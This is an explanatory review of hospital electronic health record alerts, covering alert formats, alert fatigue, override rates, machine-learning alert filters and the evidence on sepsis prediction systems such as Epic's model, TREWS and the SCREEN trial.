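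The alert told doctors about a problem with no proven specific treatment and left them to decide what to do. Wilson's next trial gave them something specific to act on. It enrolled more than 5,000 patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might worsen it, and the alerts were about those drugs. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that clinicians stopped the drugs more often and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. This design is more promising, although the subgroup benefit needs confirming.

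### How strong is the case for passive alerts?

The kidney studies also show why study design matters. Seven of 10 non-randomised studies found that kidney alerts improved patients' outcomes, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), while the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable and some of their results suggested harm. Outcomes often improve over time for other reasons, and a before-and-after study can make the alert appear responsible.

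Most of the evidence for passive prescribing alerts comes from non-randomised studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Four tested only passive alerts, and all four found better prescribing, but none was randomised. Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in 38 of 43 non-randomised studies (88%) and in 8 of 12 randomised trials (67%). If passive alerts had the same 88% chance of a good result in each non-randomised study, all four studies would succeed about 60% of the time. Their results are therefore no reason to think that passive alerts work better than interruptive ones, and randomised trials might well find improvements less often for passive alerts too.

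One of the four studies found less kidney impairment among patients. Most alert studies don't report patient outcomes; Bell and colleagues found no such results in 84% of the studies they reviewed.

The suicide-screening trial supplies some of the missing randomised evidence, though not about prescribing. Its control group saw a passive display, so it can't show how that display compares with no display. A trial with three groups (pop-up, passive display and no display) could compare the two displays with each other and with no display. To assess clinicians' judgment as well, the trial would need independent reviewers to decide whether each refusal was right, without knowing which display the clinician saw.

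### When each format is defensible

A passive display is defensible when a delay is unlikely to hurt the patient and someone has a reason to look at it. The NYU resident who went through every checklist in the evening had such a reason, but a covering surgeon might not. A passive display also suits information that a clinician will look for while making a decision, such as recent kidney results beside a drug order. A notice in a sidebar isn't enough if overlooking the advice could harm someone within hours.

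A busy clinician will tend to accept a passive default without noticing it. Such a default is reasonable when the clinician's own assessment triggers it, as in the COVID order form, and when an unnecessary order is easy to reverse and does little harm. A default that starts a drug needs much stronger evidence, because a patient could end up taking something nobody chose.

A soft stop is justified when clinicians often miss something important, the person interrupted can act on it at once, and the action is known to help. The first kidney alert didn't meet the last condition. The alert box should show the facts that might justify refusing the recommendation, and refusing should take no more effort than accepting. Interrupting may be justified for an emergency such as sepsis, but the alert still needs an acceptable PPV and a trial that follows what happens to patients.

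A hard stop needs the most accurate software because it largely replaces the clinician's decision with the software's. If nobody can get around the block, the final decision is right only when the software's objection is right. Suppose that with a soft stop, clinicians would accept 88% of correct objections and override 60% of wrong ones. A hard stop would then be more accurate only if more than about 83% of the software's objections were correct. The threshold is higher still if wrongly blocking an order does more harm than wrongly allowing one.

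Duplicate lab tests are a good candidate for a hard stop, since wrongly blocking one usually does little harm and the clinician can ask the lab to run it. Dangerous drug combinations are harder to judge. Blocking one is defensible if there is almost never a good reason to give both drugs, or if the exceptions can safely wait for approval. When an exception may be urgent, the doctor needs someone who can approve it within minutes at any hour. The hospital also has to follow up the patients whose orders it blocked, because if it only counted cancelled orders, it would record the Philadelphia delays as successes.

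## Why do clinicians stop responding to alerts, and what helps?

How a clinician responds to an alert depends partly on the other alerts they have seen. Researchers explain alert fatigue in two ways. The first is overload, where clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, and useless alerts add to the sorting. The second is desensitisation, where the same alert keeps coming back and clinicians learn that they can ignore it.

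If clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts and simplify the work around them. If clinicians have instead become desensitised, it should retire old alerts or change their appearance so that clinicians notice them again.

### A test of the two explanations

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and almost 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

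Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders.

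To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders. If novelty mattered, acceptance should have started high and then dropped. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

These results favour overload over desensitisation, but less clearly than they seem to. There were more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to read, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. But clinicians would also ignore repeats if they were desensitised, or if they had already decided against a test and had no need to decide again. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats. Six new reminders are also a weak test of desensitisation among clinicians who already saw thousands.

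Other studies did find that responses declined over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital where drug warnings appear as text under the order instead of as pop-ups. The override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first twelve, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the rise.

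Both mechanisms may well be at work. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, rates the evidence linking decision support to alert fatigue as very weak. Repeated alerts are still a good first target for a hospital, because removing them should help under either explanation.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

With the hypothetical alert introduced earlier, which had a PPV of 14%, clinicians see about seven alerts for each real case. If the software calculates a risk score, the hospital can choose the threshold at which an alert appears. The middle row below is the same alert, again with 20 ill patients among 1,000, and the other two rows use invented figures for a lower and a higher threshold:

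| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 8 | 29 | 29% |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional case caught brings more false alarms. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches four more cases but adds 69 false alarms, or about 17 per case. Going from the middle to the low one catches three more cases but adds 147 false alarms, or 49 per case.

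The table also assumes that someone acts on every true alert. The middle threshold catches a third more cases than the high one, but if the extra false alarms reduce clinicians' response rate to true alerts by more than a quarter, fewer patients get help. A drop of that size is plausible. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as it has proved right. Clinicians who did this exactly would respond to 29% of alerts at the high threshold, helping three or four of the 20 ill patients, and to 14% at the middle one, helping about two.

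Better information about the patient can reduce both false alarms and missed problems, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. AHRQ cites a review in which the PPV of drug alerts ranged from 8% to 83%, with higher values for alerts that took account of details such as lab results and other illnesses. It also describes a study in which researchers ran two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its alerts to the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was more sensitive and more specific.

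### How often do clinicians override drug alerts, and are they right?

An older review cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies.

Newer override rates vary just as much. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, notes that studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. That rate showed no clear trend from 2020 to 2024. In *User Actions within a Clinical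 Decision Support Alert* (2025), the override rate was 59.6% for an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The most common reason was that the clinician would measure the blood pressure again, which isn't really a rejection of the advice.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers count acceptance. A doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose a minute later. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared two methods in three studies that had used both. Searching the chart for later changes gave acceptance rates about twice as high as counting clicks inside the alert box. The chart method is also biased, because it includes changes the doctor would have made without the alert.

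Reviewers have also checked whether overrides were justified, usually by comparing the chart with guidelines. These are the ranges across the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list:

| Subject of the warning | Share of alerts clinicians overrode | Share of those overrides reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
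| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy and duplicate warnings, so those are good candidates to cut back. Overrides of kidney and interaction warnings look much less safe. Clinicians often gave "will monitor" as their reason for overriding, but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. One intensive care study found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The patients in the first group may have been in more danger to begin with, so the overrides didn't necessarily cause the whole difference.

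The Seoul hospital is the clearest example of why an override rate means little by itself. Cha and colleagues calculated a rate of 61.9% from computer logs. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) read emergency patients' charts for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* and found that doctors often removed an order after a warning, then placed it again within 48 hours. With these cases counted as overrides, the rate was 92.9%, but the team had chosen the 20 warnings it studied because doctors often overrode them.

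A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then judged 382 of these alerts and the doctors' responses:

| | Alerts | Doctor responded appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was clinically appropriate | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| The alert was not | 354 | 340 (96%) |
| All | 382 | 353 (92%) |

In the formula for the clinician's final accuracy, p is 0.07, a is 0.46 and b is 0.96. The doctors were right 92% of the time, almost entirely because they rejected bad advice. They weren't careless, though an administrator who saw only the override rate might think so. But they also missed more than half of the few alerts that mattered, which the 92% figure doesn't show. The system was still of some use, since 13 alerts did what they were meant to do. These findings all depend on the judgment of the reviewers, who often disagreed before discussing the cases. Their agreement on the doctors' responses was only fair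 (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

For this reason, the 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises hospitals to track response times, reasons for overrides and later harm to patients, in addition to the override rate.

### Is the burden the time or the interruption?

Alerts take up little of clinicians' time. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient pop-ups and 39% of the outpatient ones in under three seconds. The median clinician saw 12 a month, and the median total viewing time was 49 seconds a month for inpatient pop-ups and 28 seconds for outpatient ones. The paper concludes that the time alerts take is unlikely to cause alert fatigue, and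 that the interruptions and the number of trivial alerts are more likely causes.

That is an inference, because they didn't measure how interruptions affect a clinician's concentration. They also left out warnings about drug interactions and duplicates because they couldn't time them. The pop-ups were also spread very unevenly, which the median doesn't show. The busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of them, an average of 169 a month, and spent about 13 minutes on them. The clinicians in Ancker's study received roughly 430 alerts a month, which would take about 22 minutes at three seconds each. That is a small part of a month's work, but each alert could break a clinician's concentration.

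Clinicians who dismiss an alert quickly may still have read it. When Duke introduced a pop-up about high blood pressure, the median viewing time fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month. Clinicians may have stopped reading it, or they may have learned what it said.

Safety alerts made up 59 of the 75 most common kinds of pop-up, but only 4.3% of the pop-ups that clinicians saw. The rest were about missing data, billing, documentation and forgotten tasks. Clinicians kept safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the others, partly because many safety alerts took more than one click to close.

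### Deleting and repairing alerts

A rise in the acceptance rate is poor evidence that a remedy works. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review, describes a hospital that deactivated some of its drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' acceptance rose from 4.9% to 15.6%. Deleting alerts that nobody accepts could produce the same rise without any change in what pharmacists do. If they accept 49 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital deletes 686 that nobody accepted, the rate becomes 49 of 314, or 15.6%. The deletion would still spare pharmacists 686 interruptions, but only a study that follows prescriptions or patients can show whether they then pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

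In a Dutch trial, intensive care units switched to a system that showed doctors only the drug interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the stepped-wedge design, in which units switch at different times, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports the results for 9,887 patients. After the switch, patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, staff more often monitored the remaining combinations properly, and stays in intensive care were shorter. This is the best evidence that removing alerts can make the remaining ones work better, because the trial counted the drugs that patients received.

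Allergy warnings are also worth reducing. AHRQ describes two studies in which hospitals removed or modified poor warnings about penicillin-type antibiotics. Prescribing became safer, with no increase in severe allergic reactions, though the evidence is weak. The painkiller study suggests that hospitals could also cut warnings about drugs the patient has already taken. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before, compared with 4% when there was no record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explores using recorded tolerance to find false allergy alerts. However, past tolerance doesn't prove that a drug is safe for the patient. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who got a severe rash from the antibiotic vancomycin after a clinician overrode the warning because the patient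 had taken the drug before.

Some alerts need to be fixed rather than deleted. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives the example of a prompt to verify a new inpatient's home medicines. Pharmacists and physicians share the task, and the prompt appeared if a physician started before the pharmacist had finished. A high override rate can help find faults like this.

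### Ranking, rerouting and quieter formats

Ranking alerts by severity lets clinicians see at a glance which ones matter, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a large study in the 2022 review, clinicians were more likely to accept alerts with a higher severity level. This doesn't show that the labels helped, because clinicians should accept more of the severe alerts anyway. Hussain and colleagues found no sign across studies that ranked pop-ups did better. AHRQ cites one study in which ranked alerts resolved more potential drug injuries than unranked ones, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Ranking also can't help much if most of the alerts labeled severe are false.

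Sending alerts to someone else looks more promising. In the 22 studies that Hussain and colleagues could compare, prescribers accepted 39% of advice from pop-ups and 62% of advice that came in other ways. The most successful alternative was to alert a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. The pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts first and is probably more tactful than a pop-up. But only four of the studies used pharmacists, mostly for specialised subjects such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, and the comparison wasn't randomised. Pharmacists also have to deal with the false alarms, so the hospital needs enough pharmacists.

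Alerts that don't interrupt clinicians can still be irrelevant. The Seoul warnings never stopped anyone's work, yet doctors ignored more than half of the ones that mattered. A list that someone is assigned to check may work better. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, describes a tool that ranks patients by their risk of drug injury so the pharmacy team can start with those in most danger.

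### Machine-learning filters and what they may hide

A machine-learning filter predicts which alerts are worth showing and suppresses the others. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 10 studies of AI for hospital drug alerts, some of which tested filters and others new alerts. In the studies that compared the number of alerts with the ordinary system's, AI reduced it by 14% to 90%. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and no study had tested its system on external data.

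A system that gives fewer, more relevant alerts can still miss more problems. One of the two systems in use, an AI at an Israeli hospital, gave alerts for 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older rules. Reviewers found 85% of the AI's alerts clinically relevant, compared with 16% of the rules' alerts. For every 1,000 prescriptions, that is about 3 relevant alerts from the AI and 59 from the rules. If the hospital had replaced the rules with the AI, clinicians would have lost most of the relevant alerts. Instead, it used the AI alongside the rules, and most of the AI's alerts concerned problems that arose after the prescription, which the rules didn't monitor.

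A filter that learns from clinicians' past responses can also learn their mistakes. In a US study of 3.5 million alerts, the best filter could suppress 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that clinicians would act on, but clinicians don't always act on the right alerts. In Seoul, a filter that perfectly predicted doctors' responses would have hidden the 15 appropriate alerts that they wrongly ignored. The acceptance rate would have looked excellent, but no doctor would have had another chance to notice those problems.

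Recent studies mostly measure how much alert numbers fall. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) describes AI that screens alerts from heart monitors implanted under the skin. After clinics switched it on, clinicians reviewed 41% fewer alerts (2,509, down from 4,261), but suppression by the AI accounts for only 1,007 of the 1,752 fewer alerts. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026), filters cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5, but the study couldn't show whether the remaining alerts would still identify a patient who was getting worse. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested machine-learning alerts prospectively in outpatient care, but without a control group.

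Before relying on a filter, a hospital can test whether it would suppress important alerts. The Israeli hospital first ran its system silently for several months so that staff could study the output before doctors saw it. In a similar trial of a filter, clinicians would still see every alert while the software recorded which ones it would have suppressed. Independent reviewers could then check a random sample of those without knowing how the clinician had responded. If they checked 300 and found none that mattered, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. For a filter that suppresses 50,000 alerts a year, that could mean up to 500 missed important warnings, so the sample needs to be much larger when the alerts concern potentially fatal problems.

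## How do hospital staff respond to sepsis warnings?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects more than 1.7 million US adults a year and kills about 350,000 of them (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024, *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*).

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. That is a reason to warn early, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse and fast breathing, are also common in patients who don't have sepsis. By the time the signs are clear, staff often already suspect sepsis. A warning therefore helps only if the patient has sepsis and nobody has recognised it yet.

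Experts don't agree on who has sepsis, so whether an alert is false can depend on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them.

### From trigger to treatment

Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward records that a patient is breathing fast and has low blood pressure. These are two of the three signs in qSOFA, a short bedside score (the third is an altered mental state). In SCREEN, a large trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia, two signs within 12 hours triggered an alert. The trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a pop-up in the EHR and a message on the charge nurse's handheld device. The alert included instructions for the nurse to notify a doctor and for the doctor to assess the patient. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was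 likely, staff would usually do blood tests and give antibiotics and fluids.

Sepsis software depends on the data staff enter, so the response can fail before any alert appears. Several National Health Service (NHS) staff in England interviewed for *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) said that busy colleagues entered observations some time after taking them. The warning may also reach the wrong person. Clinicians told Owoyemi and colleagues that they dismissed alerts about patients when they weren't on the patient's main care team.

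Even when a clinician agrees with the alert, treatment may be incomplete or late. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues followed 3,269 patients whose clinicians had answered an alert by indicating that sepsis was likely. For 1,377 of them (42%), part of the recommended three-hour treatment was still missing with an hour or less left before the deadline. Without a further reminder, clinicians placed all the orders on time for 21.1% of these patients, and only 17.1% received everything on time. A better prediction would not have helped, since the clinicians had already recognised that sepsis was likely.

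### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a major electronic health record vendor, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

University of Michigan researchers tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to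 define sepsis, which the researchers considered imprecise.

At the threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total. Of those flagged, 843 developed sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Clinicians had given most of the 843 timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 had not been treated in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged, and that ratio matters more than the PPV to a doctor deciding whether to read the next alert.

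Version 1 also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by treating it. Kamran and colleagues tested the model in 77,582 patients and found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lowest AUROC in outside tests of version 1 was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

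Mirugwe (2026) states in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's sepsis alerts in 2023. The article is an opinion piece and gives the figure second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the validation studies.

Owoyemi and colleagues asked five resident doctors and five nurses at a Chicago hospital that used version 1 why they dismissed its alerts. Some of their reasons show sound judgment. Clinicians closed the alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, or when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis. In the second case the alert may well be correct but useless, and a log would still record a dismissal.

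Clinicians also dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent work, which is more worrying because they couldn't reopen them. It wasn't clear from the screen why an alert had appeared, which made it harder for nurses to discuss the patient with doctors. All five people who saw the alert once a day or less liked it, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but newer studies also found dissatisfaction with sepsis alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative. Many trainees in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

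### Is the newer Epic model better?

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different machine-learning method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 2 did better everywhere:

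| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 also performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (which helps show whether the organs are getting enough blood). Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the health system. This is an improvement on a model that mostly followed clinicians' suspicions. But version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases at one hospital.

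Staff would still face a heavy burden of 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues show how a standard evaluation can hide this burden. They ran an untuned version 2 silently in three Boston-area hospitals. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, they found six false alerts for every true one. They found 24 when they checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

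To reduce the number of alerts, many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm mutes a later, correct warning about the same patient. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, but a hospital that does this should check which true warnings it loses. It could, for example, end the mute when the score rises sharply.

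Dutta and colleagues also ran version 2 silently after tuning it for their nine hospitals near Boston. At one threshold, staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, so some of the model's apparent accuracy still came from predictions made after a clinician had begun to investigate. None of the three studies measured how staff responded to version 2 or whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

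### TREWS asks for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also uses machine learning but requires more input from the clinician. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page in the EHR with sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation and managing treatment. After an alert, the doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. The page lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important ones. The doctor can then order treatment from the same page.

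The pause button is useful because it gives doctors an option besides accepting or dismissing the warning. Early in an illness, it is often too soon to know whether a patient has sepsis, and a doctor who has to choose between yes and no will probably close the alert.

The developers also agreed to clinicians' request that the software wait for a sign of organ trouble before giving an alert. This delayed the warning but gave doctors something to check at the bedside.

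Over two years in five hospitals, the system gave 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 34% of all alerts.

The 38% can't be compared directly with Epic's PPV because it measures how often clinicians agreed with the alert, and the alert itself may have influenced some of them. These figures also don't show how many patients whose alerts were dismissed turned out to have sepsis. Counting those patients would be the best test of whether the screen supports good judgment, and it could also persuade sceptics. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would make them act on a warning before symptoms appeared, and one suggestion was seeing that patients whose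 alerts they had dismissed went on to develop sepsis.

The researchers interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. Most couldn't explain how the model differed from the simple rules it had replaced, and some wrongly thought that it checked for fixed thresholds. They still trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could question the people who built it. They saw it as a "second pair of eyes" and relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency doctor said. Some also worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and let the tool decide.

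These are clinicians' own accounts of how they decide, and people may not notice when a machine influences them. Several of the researchers had also developed the system. Still, the response rate comes from computer logs, and it is far higher than the one reported for Epic's first model. The confirm-or-dismiss screen may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested it separately, and TREWS also had a better model, more training and a team on hand to fix problems.

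### Did prompt responses save lives?

In the best-known result for TREWS, Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly classifies this as a cohort study, though Mirugwe calls it a trial. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a late response, and both groups had the alert.

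A prompt response may be a sign of other things that help patients survive. A well-staffed ward answers alerts faster and notices a falling blood pressure sooner. Sepsis is easier to confirm in patients with typical symptoms than in patients with a confusing mix of illnesses, who may also be more likely to die. A patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has answered it, is counted as having had a late response.

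An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert that makes no difference to anyone's survival. Half are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die, and half are on overstretched wards, where 16% die:

| | Prompt responses | Deaths | Late responses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Overstretched wards | 150 | 24 | 350 | 56 |
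| Total | 550 | 64 (11.6%) | 450 | 66 (14.7%) |

Suppose an alert saves nobody, but when more staff are available, they respond to it faster and fewer patients die. Mortality could then be 3 percentage points lower after a prompt response, and adjusting for age and illness would not remove the difference. In the real study, the researchers adjusted for many factors, and prompt treatment of sepsis probably does save lives. But to learn how many lives an alert saves, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians receive it with similar patients whose clinicians don't.

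### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and included 60,055 patients on the wards of five hospitals. The software ran on every ward, but the alerts were silent at first and became visible to staff on one ward after another, in random order. Patients on wards with silent alerts served as the comparison group. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each visible alert. The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025, and Critical Care Reviews analyses them in detail.

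With visible alerts, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73.4% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72.3%. Far fewer patients got prompt tests or treatment:

| Patients who triggered an alert | Visible alerts | Silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures at some point on the ward | 60.3% | 49.9% |
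| New antibiotics at some point on the ward | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Acknowledging an alert therefore didn't reliably lead to action. Some of the inaction was probably justified, since a patient can have two qSOFA signs without having sepsis, but the trial's figures don't show how much.

Before adjustment, about the same share of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts (3.2%) as with silent ones (3.1%). After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

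The two results can both be right. Every ward started with silent alerts and ended with visible ones, so patients in the visible-alert group generally came later, when more of them had COVID (11.8% compared with 5.2%). More also had weakened immune systems. If later patients were sicker, the alert could have helped even though death rates were equal. The researchers had planned in advance to adjust for the time period, but the evidence for a benefit depends entirely on whether their statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

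A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. The adjusted result amounts to one life saved for every 206 patients on the wards, or about 143 lives in the visible-alert group. Only 4,299 patients in that group triggered an alert. The raw differences suggest that about 370 more of them got new antibiotics than would have with silent alerts, and about 330 more got prompt fluids. If these extra treatments explained the whole benefit, they would have saved one life for every two or three additional patients treated, which is hard to believe. Some of the benefit may have come from faster treatment of patients who would have had antibiotics anyway, or from the training, feedback and audits that came with the alerts. If the training, feedback and audits contributed, a hospital that installed only the pop-up would benefit less.

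There were also signs of harm. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher for an infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. It is odd that these emergency calls rose while deaths fell, which suggests that the adjustment may not have worked equally well for every outcome. SCREEN is the best evidence so far that sepsis alerts might save lives, but it isn't conclusive.

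### Alerts across the NHS

Honeyford and colleagues had no randomised groups, but they followed hospitals for much longer. They studied 607,980 patients in three NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals) who had infections that can lead to sepsis. One trust used a paper screening tool. In the simplest comparison, deaths fell after all three trusts introduced screening. After adjustment for earlier trends and differences between patients, only one trust had a significant overall fall, with 14% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 21%). That trust's alert also used blood test results, and mortality there had been rising before the alert was introduced.

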